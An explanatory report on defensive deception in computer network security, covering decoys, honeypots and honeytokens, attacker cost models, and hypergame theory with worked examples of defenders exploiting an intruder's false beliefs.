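# Defensive deception in cybersecurity: hypergames, strategic surprise and the attacker's cost

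## What is defensive deception, and which costs can it impose on an attacker?

Defensive deception in cybersecurity is the use of measures that mislead an attacker about the system under attack. A defender may add fake machines to a network, plant a password that gives no access, hide the monitoring software, or have a server report the wrong operating system. The practice goes back at least to the 1980s. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) lists the work that Cliff Stoll described in his book *The Cuckoo's Egg* among the earliest documented cases, and Fred Cohen's Deception Toolkit (1997) among the first public tools.

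Under the definition that Almeshekah and Spafford adapt from earlier work by Yuill, defensive deception must create a false belief that leads the attacker to act, or refrain from acting, in a way that benefits the defender. Most security controls respond to attackers' actions, as when a firewall blocks a connection or an intrusion detection system flags one. Deception works earlier, by influencing what attackers perceive.

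### An intruder who has to learn the network

*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) divides an attack into six stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target from outside. Delivery gets a malicious email or file to the target, and exploitation uses a weakness there to run the attacker's code. Command and control sets up a channel for controlling the captured machine, lateral movement takes the attacker from that machine to others, and in exfiltration the attacker steals the data. False information about a system's configuration is suited to deceiving an attacker who is still outside, while fake files and credentials are suited to deceiving one who has got in.

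The intruder who matters most here already has a foothold in the network, meaning control of one ordinary machine, perhaps through a stolen password, but doesn't know the network's layout. To find a database worth stealing, the intruder sends packets to addresses to see which ones answer, examines the replies for information, and tries passwords. Security practitioners call this discovery, which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* describes as research into the target environment to learn what the attacker can access or control.

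Accurate replies help such an intruder. Almeshekah and Spafford point out that attackers often arrive with a list of known weaknesses and try them in turn, and that a prompt refusal from a patched system reveals that the defender knows about the weakness and has fixed it. The attacker moves on to the next one, while the defender frequently learns nothing from the attempt. Almeshekah and Spafford see an opportunity for deception here, because attackers rarely question a computer's replies. Attackers can also find things out without probing. *Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers* lists direct observation, investigation, and learning from other people as three routes to discovery, and a defender who hides something by deception has to defeat whichever route the attacker takes.

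### Decoys, honeypots, honeytokens and hardening

Vendors and researchers use the field's terms so loosely that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre plans to standardise them, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics*. The definitions below apply throughout this report.

A decoy is a fake machine, account, file or service. It has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) describes the resulting alert as high-confidence and says it also reveals where the attacker is in the network.

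A honeypot is a decoy system that an attacker can interact with and that records what the attacker does. Zhu and colleagues distinguish low-interaction honeypots from high-interaction ones, which cost more but are harder to recognise as decoys. The glossary in *Key Terms* (2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, uses "honeypot" only for the low-interaction kind. Ferguson-Walter thinks the work of keeping a high-interaction honeypot safe, realistic and current makes it impractical for many networks. Because honeypots attract hostile code, the US government's standard control on decoys, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings* reproduces, calls for isolation so that the code cannot spread to working systems.

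A honeytoken is a fake credential, key or record whose use reveals an intruder. Some vendors sell it as a canary credential. An early article on Symantec's website described it as a honeypot that is not a computer. A typical honeytoken is a cloud account password stored in a configuration file. Any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm.

Hardening means removing or closing real weaknesses, such as by installing a patch, shutting an unneeded port or demanding a second factor at login. MITRE's catalogue of defences, in its entry *Harden*, defines it as raising the opportunity cost of breaking in, so deception is not the only defence that imposes costs on an attacker. Hardening still works when the attacker knows about it, since a patched hole stays closed, but a decoy stops wasting the attacker's time once it is recognised. For this reason, Almeshekah and Spafford advise against treating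 deception as a primary defence.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

The usual classification of deceptive methods comes from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied deception in general. They hold that every deception combines dissimulation, which hides something real, with simulation, which shows something false. Each comes in three forms. The computing examples in the table come from Almeshekah and Spafford.

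| Form | What the defender does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Makes a real thing seem absent | A remote-login service answers a known hostile address as if it were out of order |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes a real thing look like something else | A file that works as a silent alarm looks like any other file |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Buries a real thing among similar ones | The password database stores a user's real password hash among several false ones |
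| Mimicking (showing) | Imitates something that exists | A Windows 7 machine responds as Windows XP would |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates something new and false | A honeypot poses as one more server |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention to something of little value | A honeypot looks more vulnerable than the machines around it |

"Decoying" in this scheme means only drawing attention, while a "decoy" as defined above may also mimic or invent. A single device usually both shows something false and hides something real. For example, a honeypot shows a false server and must hide its recording software to be believed.

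Whaley fit an exhaustive list of magic tricks into the scheme's nine pairings of a hiding form with a showing form, but the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) cautioned that nobody had yet established whether independent judges would sort the same tricks the same way. The scheme still works well enough as a checklist. Zhu and colleagues conclude from it that, in practice, hiding mostly protects assets and fakes mostly catch attackers.

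### Detection, delay, deterrence and prevention

People who claim that deception "works" often don't distinguish between several different results, such as protecting an asset and catching an attacker. Suppose an intruder finds a planted administrator password on a laptop and uses it to log in to a fake database server.

Detection means the defender learns of the intrusion, even if the intruder is unaffected and may never learn that an alarm went off. Delay means the intruder reaches the real database later than they otherwise would, for example because they spent an afternoon copying worthless records. Deterrence means the attacker decides to stop or not to start, because they fear the consequences or doubt that the attack would achieve anything. Prevention means the attack fails whatever the attacker decides.

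*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, an engineering guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines deter, delay and detect much as above but splits prevention, which it calls "preclude", into three effects. To expunge is to remove resources known or suspected to be corrupted, to preempt is to forestall the conditions under which an attack could occur, and to negate is to create conditions under which an attack can occur but should do no harm. The guide also adds "exert", which means making the attacker spend more effort or resources to get the same result. Imposed cost is the extra time, effort, money or risk that an attacker bears because of the defence. It therefore covers delay and exertion, plus the risk that comes with possible detection.

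Deception can produce one of these effects without the others. A honeytoken with a silent alarm detects an intruder but need not slow them down, while a decoy that nobody monitors takes up an intruder's time without alerting anyone. A login banner warning of decoys might deter some intruders but make the rest more careful about what they touch. Prevention is the hardest effect for deception to achieve alone, because the real database is as easy to break into as it was before. It usually needs a second step, such as a security team seeing the alarm and disconnecting the laptop.

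In its summary, NIST credits deception with lowering the chance that an attack occurs and the chance that it does harm, but not with limiting the size of the harm. The guide also warns against assuming that any effect is complete, and acknowledges that its analysis identifies possible effects but cannot assess how strongly an attacker would feel them.

### When an attacker carries on

Deterrence is a matter of the attacker's own sums. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, write them as

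U = p·q·V − C

where p is the attacker's perceived probability of reaching the asset; q, between 0 and 1, is how authentic and useful the attacker expects the prize to be; V is what the asset is worth to the attacker; and C is the cost of the operation. The operation stays attractive while U is above zero. Deception can act on three of the four terms. It raises C by wasting effort, lowers p by making the path to the asset uncertain, and lowers q by giving the attacker reason to suspect that the data are fake.

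In an example with invented figures, an attacker values a customer database at $100,000, estimates a 50% chance of reaching it, is certain that it is genuine, and expects to spend $20,000. Then U = 0.5 × 1 × 100,000 − 20,000 = +30,000, and the attacker goes ahead. If the defender deploys decoys and the attacker begins to suspect this, the attacker might now estimate a 30% chance of reaching the database, be only 80% confident that the data is genuine, and expect to spend $35,000. Then U = 0.3 × 0.8 × 100,000 − 35,000 = −11,000, and a rational attacker gives up.

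Neither change would have been enough alone, since U is still +15,000 if only the cost rises and +4,000 if only the beliefs change. The result also depends heavily on V. At the new values of p, q and C, the attacker breaks even when V is about $146,000, so one who values the database at $1 million carries on. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues accept this limit. They expect deception to delay a mission-driven attacker, for whom V is practically unbounded, and to provide intelligence. They look for deterrence among opportunistic and automated mass attackers, who can easily go elsewhere.

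In this condition, p and q are the attacker's perceptions. A silent alarm may cause the operation to fail without changing U, because the attacker does not know about it. A defender who wants the intruder to keep wasting time in a honeypot must keep p and q high, whereas deterrence requires them to be low. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues therefore treat attrition and deterrence as separate operating points, and a defender has to choose between them.

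Timing also matters, because an attacker who reconsiders halfway should count only the costs still to come. Ten thousand dollars already lost in a honeypot is a real cost, but it gives a rational attacker no reason to stop unless it changes what they expect from continuing.

A defender cannot read p, q or V from a log file. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues also propose a "deception exchange rate" that compares the effort attackers expend with what the defender spends, but they measured only the defender's side. The condition is best used to make a claim about deterrence specific by identifying which term changed and by how much.

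### How much effort decoys dilute

MITRE distinguishes deception that misleads, by making one wrong alternative attractive, from deception that increases ambiguity, as large numbers of lookalike decoys do. Dilution, a component of C that is simple to calculate, is the share of attempts that attackers waste because they cannot tell decoys from real targets.

If a network has n real machines and m decoys, an intruder who picks among them at random has an m/(n + m) chance of hitting a decoy on each attempt. The Tularosa study of professional red teamers (people whom organisations hire to attack their networks) used 50 of each. With that layout, an intruder picking at random would waste half of their attempts on average.

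Often the intruder wants one particular machine. If there are N machines, including decoys, and the intruder tries them in random order without repeats, the target is equally likely to be in any position. The expected number of tries is therefore the average of the numbers from 1 to N, which is (N + 1)/2. With 50 real machines and no decoys, that is 25.5 tries. Adding 50 decoys raises it to 50.5. Each decoy adds half a try on average, so if a try takes twenty minutes, the 50 decoys add a little over eight hours.

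The 50 decoys double the length of the search, but the delay is limited because an intruder who keeps going still finds the machine. An intruder content with *any* real machine is barely delayed, needing about two tries on average instead of one. The decoys are far more useful for detection, provided each has an alarm and someone responds to it. The intruder then escapes notice only by reaching the target before any of the decoys, and the chance of that is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

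Real attackers do not choose machines at random, although the reasoning so far assumes they do. Ferguson-Walter reports an early case study in which a three-person red team, unaware of any decoys, attacked a live research network. Decoys made up 19 per cent of the machines on the subnet but drew 83 per cent of the exploits, because the team went for whatever looked most vulnerable. One team without a comparison group cannot establish a general rate, but the result shows that the proportion of decoys on a network can greatly understate their effect. It can also overstate it, since dilution falls to zero if the attacker can recognise the decoys, however many there are.

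### Players, strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

If an attacker chooses targets by how they look, the defender can plan their appearance with that in mind. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each side anticipates the other's choices. A player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, here the attacker and the defender. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which is pure if it specifies a single course and mixed if it assigns probabilities to several. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

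Suppose a defender stores a real payroll file on one of two servers and a fake on the other, and the attacker has time to open only one. The attacker's payoff is 1 for the real file and 0 for the fake, and the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. If the defender always puts the real file on the same server, an attacker who works this out always wins. In equilibrium, each picks a server at random with equal probability, and the attacker succeeds half the time.

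That calculation assumes the attacker knows that one of the files is fake. Zhu and colleagues list such assumptions, especially that players hold correct beliefs about each other's moves, among the common limitations of game theory. The problem is acute for deception, because an attacker who has never considered that the payroll file might be fake is playing a different game from the one the defender set up.

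## What is a hypergame, and how does it represent a deceived attacker?

A hypergame is a model of a conflict in which the players may each be playing a different game. Peter Bennett introduced the idea in a 1977 paper in the journal *Omega*. He dropped the usual assumption that players' beliefs are correct and gave each player a perceptual game, the game that player believes is under way. In the payroll example, an unsuspecting attacker's perceptual game contains only genuine files, while the defender's contains a fake.

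Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as

H = (N, {Gᵢ})

where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i perceives it. Each Gᵢ lists the players that i knows about, the actions that i thinks each of them has, and the outcomes that i thinks each of them prefers. An attacker can be wrong about any of these. They may overlook something that exists, such as a hidden sensor, or believe in something that doesn't, such as a customer database on a decoy.

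### From the fall of France to computer networks

Bennett and M. R. Dando applied the idea in 1979 to the German defeat of France in 1940. *Hypergames* (Crook, 2022) gives payoff tables for the case. In the Allies' game, Germany can attack either in the north or at the Maginot Line, the chain of forts along the Franco-German border. The German game has a third option, an attack through the Ardennes, and includes an outcome worth 5 to Germany and 0 to the Allies. No outcome in the Allies' table is that bad for them, so they could choose sensibly within their own game and still suffer a disaster.

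Trencsenyi and colleagues credit Bennett (1980), in *Hypergames*, with the term "strategic surprise" for what happened to the Allies. Here it means using an action that is missing from the opponent's perceptual game. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors in which one player has never heard of scissors. Under the usual scoring, that player reasons correctly from an incomplete list of moves and always chooses paper, because it beats rock and ties with itself. The opponent, who knows all three moves, plays scissors and wins every time.

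Hypergames reached computer security through information warfare. In 2002, Kopp's *Shannon, Hypergames and Information Warfare* combined them with Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to describe the basic strategies for attacking an opponent's information. House and Cybenko applied hypergames to cyber attack and defence in 2010. Gibson's *Applied Hypergame Theory for Network Defense* then proposed them as a foundation for defences that adjust to misperception and misinformation.

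In *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues (2018) built a hypergame for defensive deception. It consists of three games, (G, Gᴬ, Gᴰ). G is the true game, with the actual moves and payoffs. Gᴬ is the attacker's perception of G, and Gᴰ is the defender's. The letter after a vertical bar shows whose perception is meant, so uᴬ is the attacker's true payoff and uᴬ|ᴬ is the payoff the attacker believes they will get. The defender aims to shape the perceived payoffs so that the attacker picks a move with a poor true payoff.

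Ferguson-Walter and colleagues draw game trees in which the attacker tries to log in, fails, and decides whether to wait or to change their network address. The defender's tree includes a move that temporarily slows new connections, but the attacker is mistaken about which moves the defender has. The attacker may therefore attribute the failure to something else and choose the wrong remedy.

Bennett's hypergames don't need a true game, since the perceptual games alone are enough to predict what each player will do. Adding a true game lets an analyst score the result and model a mistaken defender, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues assume an omniscient defender who knows or controls the real moves and payoffs. They also distinguish a "naive" attacker, who is unaware that deception may be in use, from a "sophisticated" one, and use a naive attacker in their example for simplicity.

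### Who knows that the games differ?

To plan around the attacker's error, the defender must know about it. Hypergame theorists use levels to record who knows what.

Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, call the defender player 1 and the attacker player 2. Their level-1 hypergame is the pair of perceptual games,

HG¹ = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩

in which neither player knows that the other sees things differently. Suppose a company retires a test server but leaves it running under the name "finance-db". An intruder takes it for the finance database, and the company's security team has forgotten that it exists. The intruder may waste a day on it, but the team cannot plan for that day or make use of it.

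If the team planted the machine and knows that the intruder has fallen for it, the situation is a level-2 hypergame,

HG² = ⟨HG¹, G₂⟩

The defender now sees both games, which together form HG¹, while the attacker still sees only G₂. Defensive deception aims to create this arrangement. When it succeeds, the defender can predict the attacker's behaviour from G₂ and choose a response using G₁.

Hypergames can have higher levels. In a third-level hypergame, a player also reasons about what an opponent believes about someone else's game. An intruder who has recognised the decoy and knows the team still thinks it is working could pretend to be fooled. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level because experiments suggest people seldom reason more deeply.

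### Which actions make sense to a deceived attacker?

A defender who knows the attacker's perceptual game must still predict what the attacker will do. The older method was to find a Nash equilibrium in that game, assume that the attacker would play their part in it, and work out the best reply. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, objected that even a rational player who knows the game may not choose an equilibrium action. Sasaki also saw no good reason to stop the chain of "what I think you think" at a fixed level.

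Sasaki's alternative is the subjectively rationalizable action, which is a best response, in the player's own perceptual game, to the actions the player expects from opponents. Each expected action must in turn be a best response in the game the player believes that opponent is playing, and so on without end.

Nobody can check an endless chain, so Sasaki added a condition called inside common knowledge. It holds when a player believes that everyone sees the same game as they do, that everyone knows this, and so on. A deceived attacker who suspects nothing meets this condition. Sasaki proved that the chain then reduces to a standard procedure on a single game, which repeatedly deletes actions that could never be a best response until no such actions remain. The attacker's remaining actions are the subjectively rationalizable ones, and the defender can look for best responses to them in the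 defender's own game.

This gives less precise predictions than the equilibrium method. In Sasaki's worked example, player i has three actions, a, b and c, and believes that player j sees a game with a single Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium method predicts that i will play c. But all three of j's actions survive the deletion procedure, and i's best response to two of them is b, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Sasaki therefore predicts that i may choose either b or c. In fact, j doesn't know that action c exists and plays an action against which c earns i nothing. The term "subjectively" is used because choosing c made sense only given i's view of the game.

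A defender who relies on the sharper prediction needs some reason to think that the attacker really does play the equilibrium.

### One round with two servers

Researchers traditionally ranked the outcomes in hypergames without putting numbers on them. *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*, by Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima, extended the model to numerical payoffs and mixed strategies, which a defender with limited staff needs.

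Suppose an attacker finds two servers, A and B, and has time to attack only one. The defender has the staff to guard only one. The attacker believes that A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and attacking a guarded server yields 0. The attacker is right about B, but A is actually a decoy, and the attacker loses 2 by attacking it, whether or not it is guarded. For simplicity, assume that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains and gains whatever the attacker loses.

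| Attacker's choice | Believed payoff if defender guards A | Believed payoff if defender guards B | True payoff if defender guards A | True payoff if defender guards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Attack B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The attacker solves the believed game. Let q be the probability that the defender guards A. Attacking A then yields 10(1 − q) on average, and attacking B yields 4q. If either were larger, the attacker would always choose that server and the defender would always guard it, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

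10(1 − q) = 4q, which gives q = 5/7

The attacker's probabilities can be found the same way. Let p be the probability of an attack on A. The defender expects to lose 4(1 − p) when guarding A and 10p when guarding B, and these losses are equal when p = 2/7. So the attacker attacks A with probability 2/7, expects the defender to guard A with probability 5/7, and expects to earn 20/7, or about 2.86. The attacker targets the more valuable server less often because it expects the defender to be guarding that server.

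The defender knows all this and also knows that A is a decoy. Guarding a decoy protects nothing, so the obvious reply is always to guard B. The attacker's true average payoff is then

(2/7)(−2) + (5/7)(0) = −4/7

If the defender instead guards A five times in seven, as the attacker expects, B is open five times in seven. The attacker's true payoff becomes

(2/7)(−2) + (5/7)(5/7)(4) = 72/49, or about +1.47

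For comparison, an attacker who knows that A is a decoy will attack only B. The defender will guard only B, and the attacker gets 0.

The value of deception is how much better the defender does with the attacker's misperception than without it. The defender benefits from the false belief only by acting on it. The value is 4/7 when the defender always guards B, but about −1.47 when the defender follows the expected pattern. In the second case, the defender would have done better to tell the attacker the truth about A.

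The whole gain of 4/7 comes from the cost that the deception imposes on the attacker, who wastes effort on A. The deception adds no prevention. Server B is no safer, because the defender would guard it every time even if the attacker knew the truth.

These figures assume that the attacker plays the equilibrium. Under Sasaki's weaker standard, attacking A and attacking B both make sense, since each is the best response to one of the defender's options, so the attacker might always attack B. Always guarding B would still hold that attacker to 0, while the expected pattern would give them 20/7. Guarding B is therefore safer even if the defender doesn't know how often the attacker will attack A.

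### Exploiting a false belief without contradicting it

A defender who always guards B departs from what the attacker's game predicts. This does no harm in a single round, but the attacker may notice over several rounds.

Suppose that after each round the attacker learns which server the defender guarded. They expected B to be guarded two times in seven, which would make the chance of seeing it guarded three times running (2/7)³, or about 2 per cent. When this happens, they might conclude that the defender is careless and has left A wide open, in which case they will attack A every time and lose 2 per round. Or they might conclude that nobody guards A because it holds nothing, which ends the deception.

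The defender can buy some credibility by guarding A now and then. Each time, however, B is open. If the defender guards A in a fraction g of rounds and the attacker carries on as before, the attacker's true average payoff is

−4/7 + (20/7)g

The defender loses half the benefit of the deception at g = 1/10 and all of it at g = 1/5, which is still far less often than the attacker expects to see A guarded. In this example, then, guarding A to keep the attacker deceived is not worthwhile. A defender who always guards B concedes 0 even if the attacker sees through the decoy, which is much better than conceding 1.47 to maintain the deception.

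If an attack on the decoy, A, also set off an alarm that led to the intruder's removal, the defender would gain more from the attacker's belief that A is real and would have more reason to protect that belief. How long the belief lasts also depends on the quality of the decoy. An attacker who goes for A with probability 2/7 in each round has about an 81 per cent chance of trying it at least once in five rounds. If one visit is enough to recognise A as a fake, the belief will not last long, whatever the defender guards.

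Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, studied when a false belief survives repeated play. They called a hypergame stable if its result gives the players no reason to revise their perceptions. In one version, the outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceptual game at once, so that each player sees the others act as expected. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) calls this a strong hypergame Nash equilibrium. In a weak one, each player chooses an action that belongs to some equilibrium of their own game.

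The two-server game has no outcome of the strong kind. The only equilibrium of the attacker's game is the mixture of 2/7 and 5/7, while in the true game's only equilibrium the attacker goes for B and the defender guards it. The defender therefore cannot make the best use of the attacker's false belief while appearing to share it.

### Does a deceived attacker need a hypergame?

Game theorists already had a way to model players who lack information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave each player a set of possible types. A type specifies what a player wants and what they believe about the other players' types. Each player knows their own type and assigns probabilities to the others' types. In the resulting Bayesian game, the players know all the possibilities and are uncertain only about which one is real.

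Much of the earlier research on honeypots took this form. In the models that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues review, the defender can disguise a normal system as a honeypot or vice versa. The attacker knows that either disguise is possible and must decide whether to attack. By contrast, *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that a hypergame can represent differences in perception without assigning them probabilities.

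In the two-server example, suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A is a decoy, and the defender knows whether it is. In equilibrium, a defender whose A is a decoy always guards B, and one whose A is real guards A with probability 4/7. The attacker expects to earn 8/7 instead of 20/7, but still attacks A with probability 2/7. At any other rate, a defender whose A is real would do better by always guarding the same server. If A is a decoy, the attacker's true payoff is −4/7, the same as for an attacker who suspects nothing.

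In this game, suspicion does not change the attack on A until the attacker puts the chance of a decoy above 5/6. Above that, the attacker expects to lose by attacking A even when nobody guards it, and so does not attack. A decoy can therefore work even if the attacker does not fully believe it is real, and for a single round a Bayesian model can predict the same behaviour as a hypergame.

Sasaki and Kijima (2012) proved in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* that any simple hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game in three steps. In a simple hypergame, each player believes that everyone shares their view of the game.

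1. If some player is unaware of another, add the missing player to their game with a single action, "non-participation".
2. If a player is unaware of an action, add it to their game with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever takes it, so that they are certain nobody will.
3. All the players now have the same list of players and actions and disagree only about payoffs. Turn each perceptual game into a type, and have each type assign probability 1 to the others' seeing the same game.

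Sasaki and Kijima then proved that if every player in the hypergame chooses an action from a Nash equilibrium of their own perceptual game, the rewritten game has a Bayesian equilibrium in which the players' real types choose those same actions. They also proved the converse. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extended the comparison to hypergames with nested perceptions, such as level-2 hypergames.

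Sasaki and Kijima did not conclude from this that a hypergame is just a Bayesian game in different notation. The second step treats an attacker who has never imagined an action as if they had considered it and dismissed it. If the defender has a kind of sensor that no attacker has heard of, the attacker in the rewritten game knows all about it but is sure that the defender would never switch it on, because doing so would be ruinous for the defender. Both descriptions lead to the same attack, but they differ once the attacker discovers the sensor. Sasaki and Kijima describe the reaction of someone who was truly unaware as "I didn't think of that!" That person may revise their view of the whole game, including what they think the defender stands to gain.

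Probabilities are little help at that moment, because Bayes' rule only revises the odds on possibilities a person has already considered. An attacker who was certain that A was real gave zero probability to finding fake records there, and the rule cannot update on an event of probability zero. An attacker who had never thought of decoys had not assigned them a probability at all. Sasaki likewise objects that the rewriting requires the players to be aware of every relevant possibility. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* also distinguishes games with unawareness from Harsanyi's games on the ground that a player may be unable to conceive of part of the situation.

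Sasaki and Kijima acknowledge a limit to the objection. If an action is missing from someone's perceptual game, the hypergame doesn't record whether they ruled it out or never thought of it. An analyst who wants to know how an attacker will react to a surprise has to add that information.

Hypergames are also simpler in practice than Bayesian games. A Bayesian equilibrium has to specify what every type would do, including types that exist only in a player's imagination. Sasaki and Kijima give a small two-player example with two outcomes in which each player, as they see the game, responds best to what the other actually does. One way of rewriting it as a Bayesian game produces 48 equilibria, because each relevant pair of real actions appears with every combination of choices by the imaginary types. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021)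 argues that hypergames also take less computing time, because solving one means analysing a few perceptual games, while solving a Bayesian game means finding best responses under every belief the players could reach.

The right model for a real attacker depends on which possibilities that attacker has considered. Professional intruders know that honeypots exist and may suspect that any machine is one, so a Bayesian model describes them better than a hypergame in which they have no such doubts. Hypergames are more suitable when the defender has a capability the attacker has not considered at all. Both models require the defender to know what the attacker believes. Hypergame expected utility, an extension of the theory, relaxes this requirement by weighting several guesses about the game the attacker thinks they are playing.

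## How can a defender plan around decoys that the attacker takes for real?

In the two-server example, the attacker made a single choice. A real intrusion takes many steps, and the defender can respond between them, for example by changing a firewall rule or stopping a service. A game on a graph can represent this. Each node is a state, which records which machine the attacker controls, how the network is configured and whose turn it is. Each arrow is a move between states. Kulkarni and Fu start from an attack graph, which shows how an attacker could use known weaknesses to get from machine to machine, and add the defender's countermeasures.

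### Goals in temporal logic

The players in these games have goals instead of numerical payoffs, and each player either achieves their goal or fails. Kulkarni and Fu write the goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". ◇p means that p eventually becomes true, □p means that p is always true, and p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p holds until then. A defender's goal might be

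□¬root(2)

which means that the attacker never gains root (full administrative) access to host 2. An attacker who wants the real database and wants to avoid decoys on the way has the goal

¬decoy U real

The required order of events can change the best attack. In a four-node example from Kulkarni and Fu, an attacker on node 1 who has to eventually reach node 3 (◇3) can go straight there. If the goal is ◇(2 ∧ ◇3), the attacker has to visit node 2 first. Each state therefore has to record the attacker's progress as well as their position. An automaton tracks that progress like a checklist, so the attacker's goal becomes reaching any state in which the checklist is complete. The method covers attack goals that can be completed in a finite number of moves.

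If both players perceive such a game correctly, every state is winning either for the attacker, who can force success from there, or for the defender, who can prevent it.

### Two databases with the wrong labels

Each state has labels for the facts that matter to the goals, such as whether a host is a decoy. A decoy leads the attacker to label a state wrongly, so the attacker and defender solve different games on the same graph. The defender knows about the error, which makes this a level-2 hypergame.

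Suppose a company has five hosts. Host 1 is a laptop, host 2 is a mail server and host 3 is a backup server. Host 4 is a decoy that looks like the customer database. Host 5 is the real customer database, disguised as a retired print server. The firewall has two settings, A and B, which allow an intruder different moves.

| Intruder's position | Possible moves under A | Possible moves under B |
|---|---|---|
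| Host 1, laptop | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Host 2, mail server | 1, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Host 3, backup server | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

The intruder can also wait. After each of the intruder's turns, the company chooses the setting for the next turn. Both sides see every move, but the intruder believes that host 4 is the customer database and that host 5 is worthless. In fact, opening host 5 gives the intruder the data, while opening host 4 sets off an alarm and the company disconnects them.

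In state 1A, the intruder is on host 1, the setting is A and it is the intruder's turn. In state 1d, the intruder is on host 1 and the defender is about to choose a setting. The three ordinary hosts give nine such states.

By comparison, an intruder who knows which database is real can force their way in from all nine states. These winning states are found by working backwards from host 5. A state where the intruder moves is winning for the intruder if at least one move leads to a winning state. A state where the defender moves is added only if both settings lead to one. States 2B, 3A and 3B come first, because host 5 is one move away. State 3d follows, since both settings lead to a winning state, then 1A and 2A, then 2d, 1B and 1d. This procedure, called a fixed-point iteration, stops when another round adds nothing, which here happens only after it has added all nine states.

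### Computing a defence that exploits the error

The synthesis method has three steps. "Synthesis" means that an algorithm constructs the strategy and guarantees that it meets the goal.

To find where the attacker expects to win, the defender repeats the fixed-point iteration in the attacker's perceptual game, with host 4 as the target. The iteration adds states 3A and 3B first, then 3d, then 1A and 2A, and then stops. It does not add 2d because the company could choose B, which leaves no route from the mail server to the backup server. The same goes for 1d. The intruder expects to win from the five states added, and believes that in the other four the company can keep them out by sticking to B.

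*The method keeps only the moves that look rational to the attacker.* A player who is winning in the attacker's view of the game makes only moves that preserve the win, while a losing player might make any move. An intruder on the backup server will therefore open host 4 or wait, but will not open host 5, which looks like a dead end. The rule also limits the defender. At 1d and 2d, the intruder believes that the company is winning and expects it to choose B. Choosing A would appear to give up the win, which would suggest to the intruder that their view of the game was wrong. The method removes such moves, so any strategy it finds is stealthy, meaning it never contradicts the attacker's belief.

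The defender then solves the game that remains. The goal is now for the intruder to open the decoy before the real database, and the defender assumes that the intruder takes each remaining move with nonzero probability. The algorithm works backwards from the decoy to collect states that might lead there. It then discards any state from which a remaining move could take the intruder outside that collection, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

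| State | Does the intruder expect to win? | Remaining moves | Does the decoy catch the intruder with probability one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, 2A | Yes | Go to host 3 | Yes |
| 3A, 3B | Yes | Open host 4 or wait | Yes |
| 3d | Yes | Choose A or B | Yes |
| 1B | No | Go to host 2 or wait | No |
| 2B | No | Go to host 1, open host 5 or wait | No |
| 1d, 2d | No | Choose B | No |

States 1A, 2A, 3A, 3B and 3d are safe with probability one, but only because the intruder takes the decoys for real. An informed intruder would win from all of them. The defender also cannot set a deadline, because the intruder might wait on the backup server for any number of turns before opening host 4.

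From the other four states, an attacker who expects to lose may try anything, including host 5. Kulkarni and Fu note that the attacker might also give up, which would be deterrence, but the method doesn't depend on this.

The need for stealth limits where the company is safe. If it could choose A at 1d and 2d without arousing suspicion, then 1B, 1d and 2d would be safe too. A real intruder might put the change down to a careless administrator, so the stealth condition may be stricter than necessary. The company might accept the risk of arousing suspicion at 2d, where the "correct" choice exposes the real database.

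### The disguise on the real database

The result depends on both disguising the real database and showing a false one. Without the disguise, the intruder sees two customer databases and would be satisfied with either. They then expect to win from all nine states, every move looks rational, and no state is safe with probability one. If they choose between the two databases with a coin toss, the decoy catches half of those who reach the backup server.

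The same limit applies on any network where a decoy only adds another apparent target. The set of states from which the attacker expects to win can only grow, so every move that really leads to the data still looks rational to the attacker. In Kulkarni and Fu's four-node network, node 3 is the target and node 2 is a decoy that the attacker takes for an ordinary machine on the way. An informed attacker on node 1 goes straight to node 3 if the current layout allows it. An uninformed attacker sees no difference between that route and the one through node 2. The defender's position is therefore only positive winning, meaning that the defence has a nonzero chance of succeeding.

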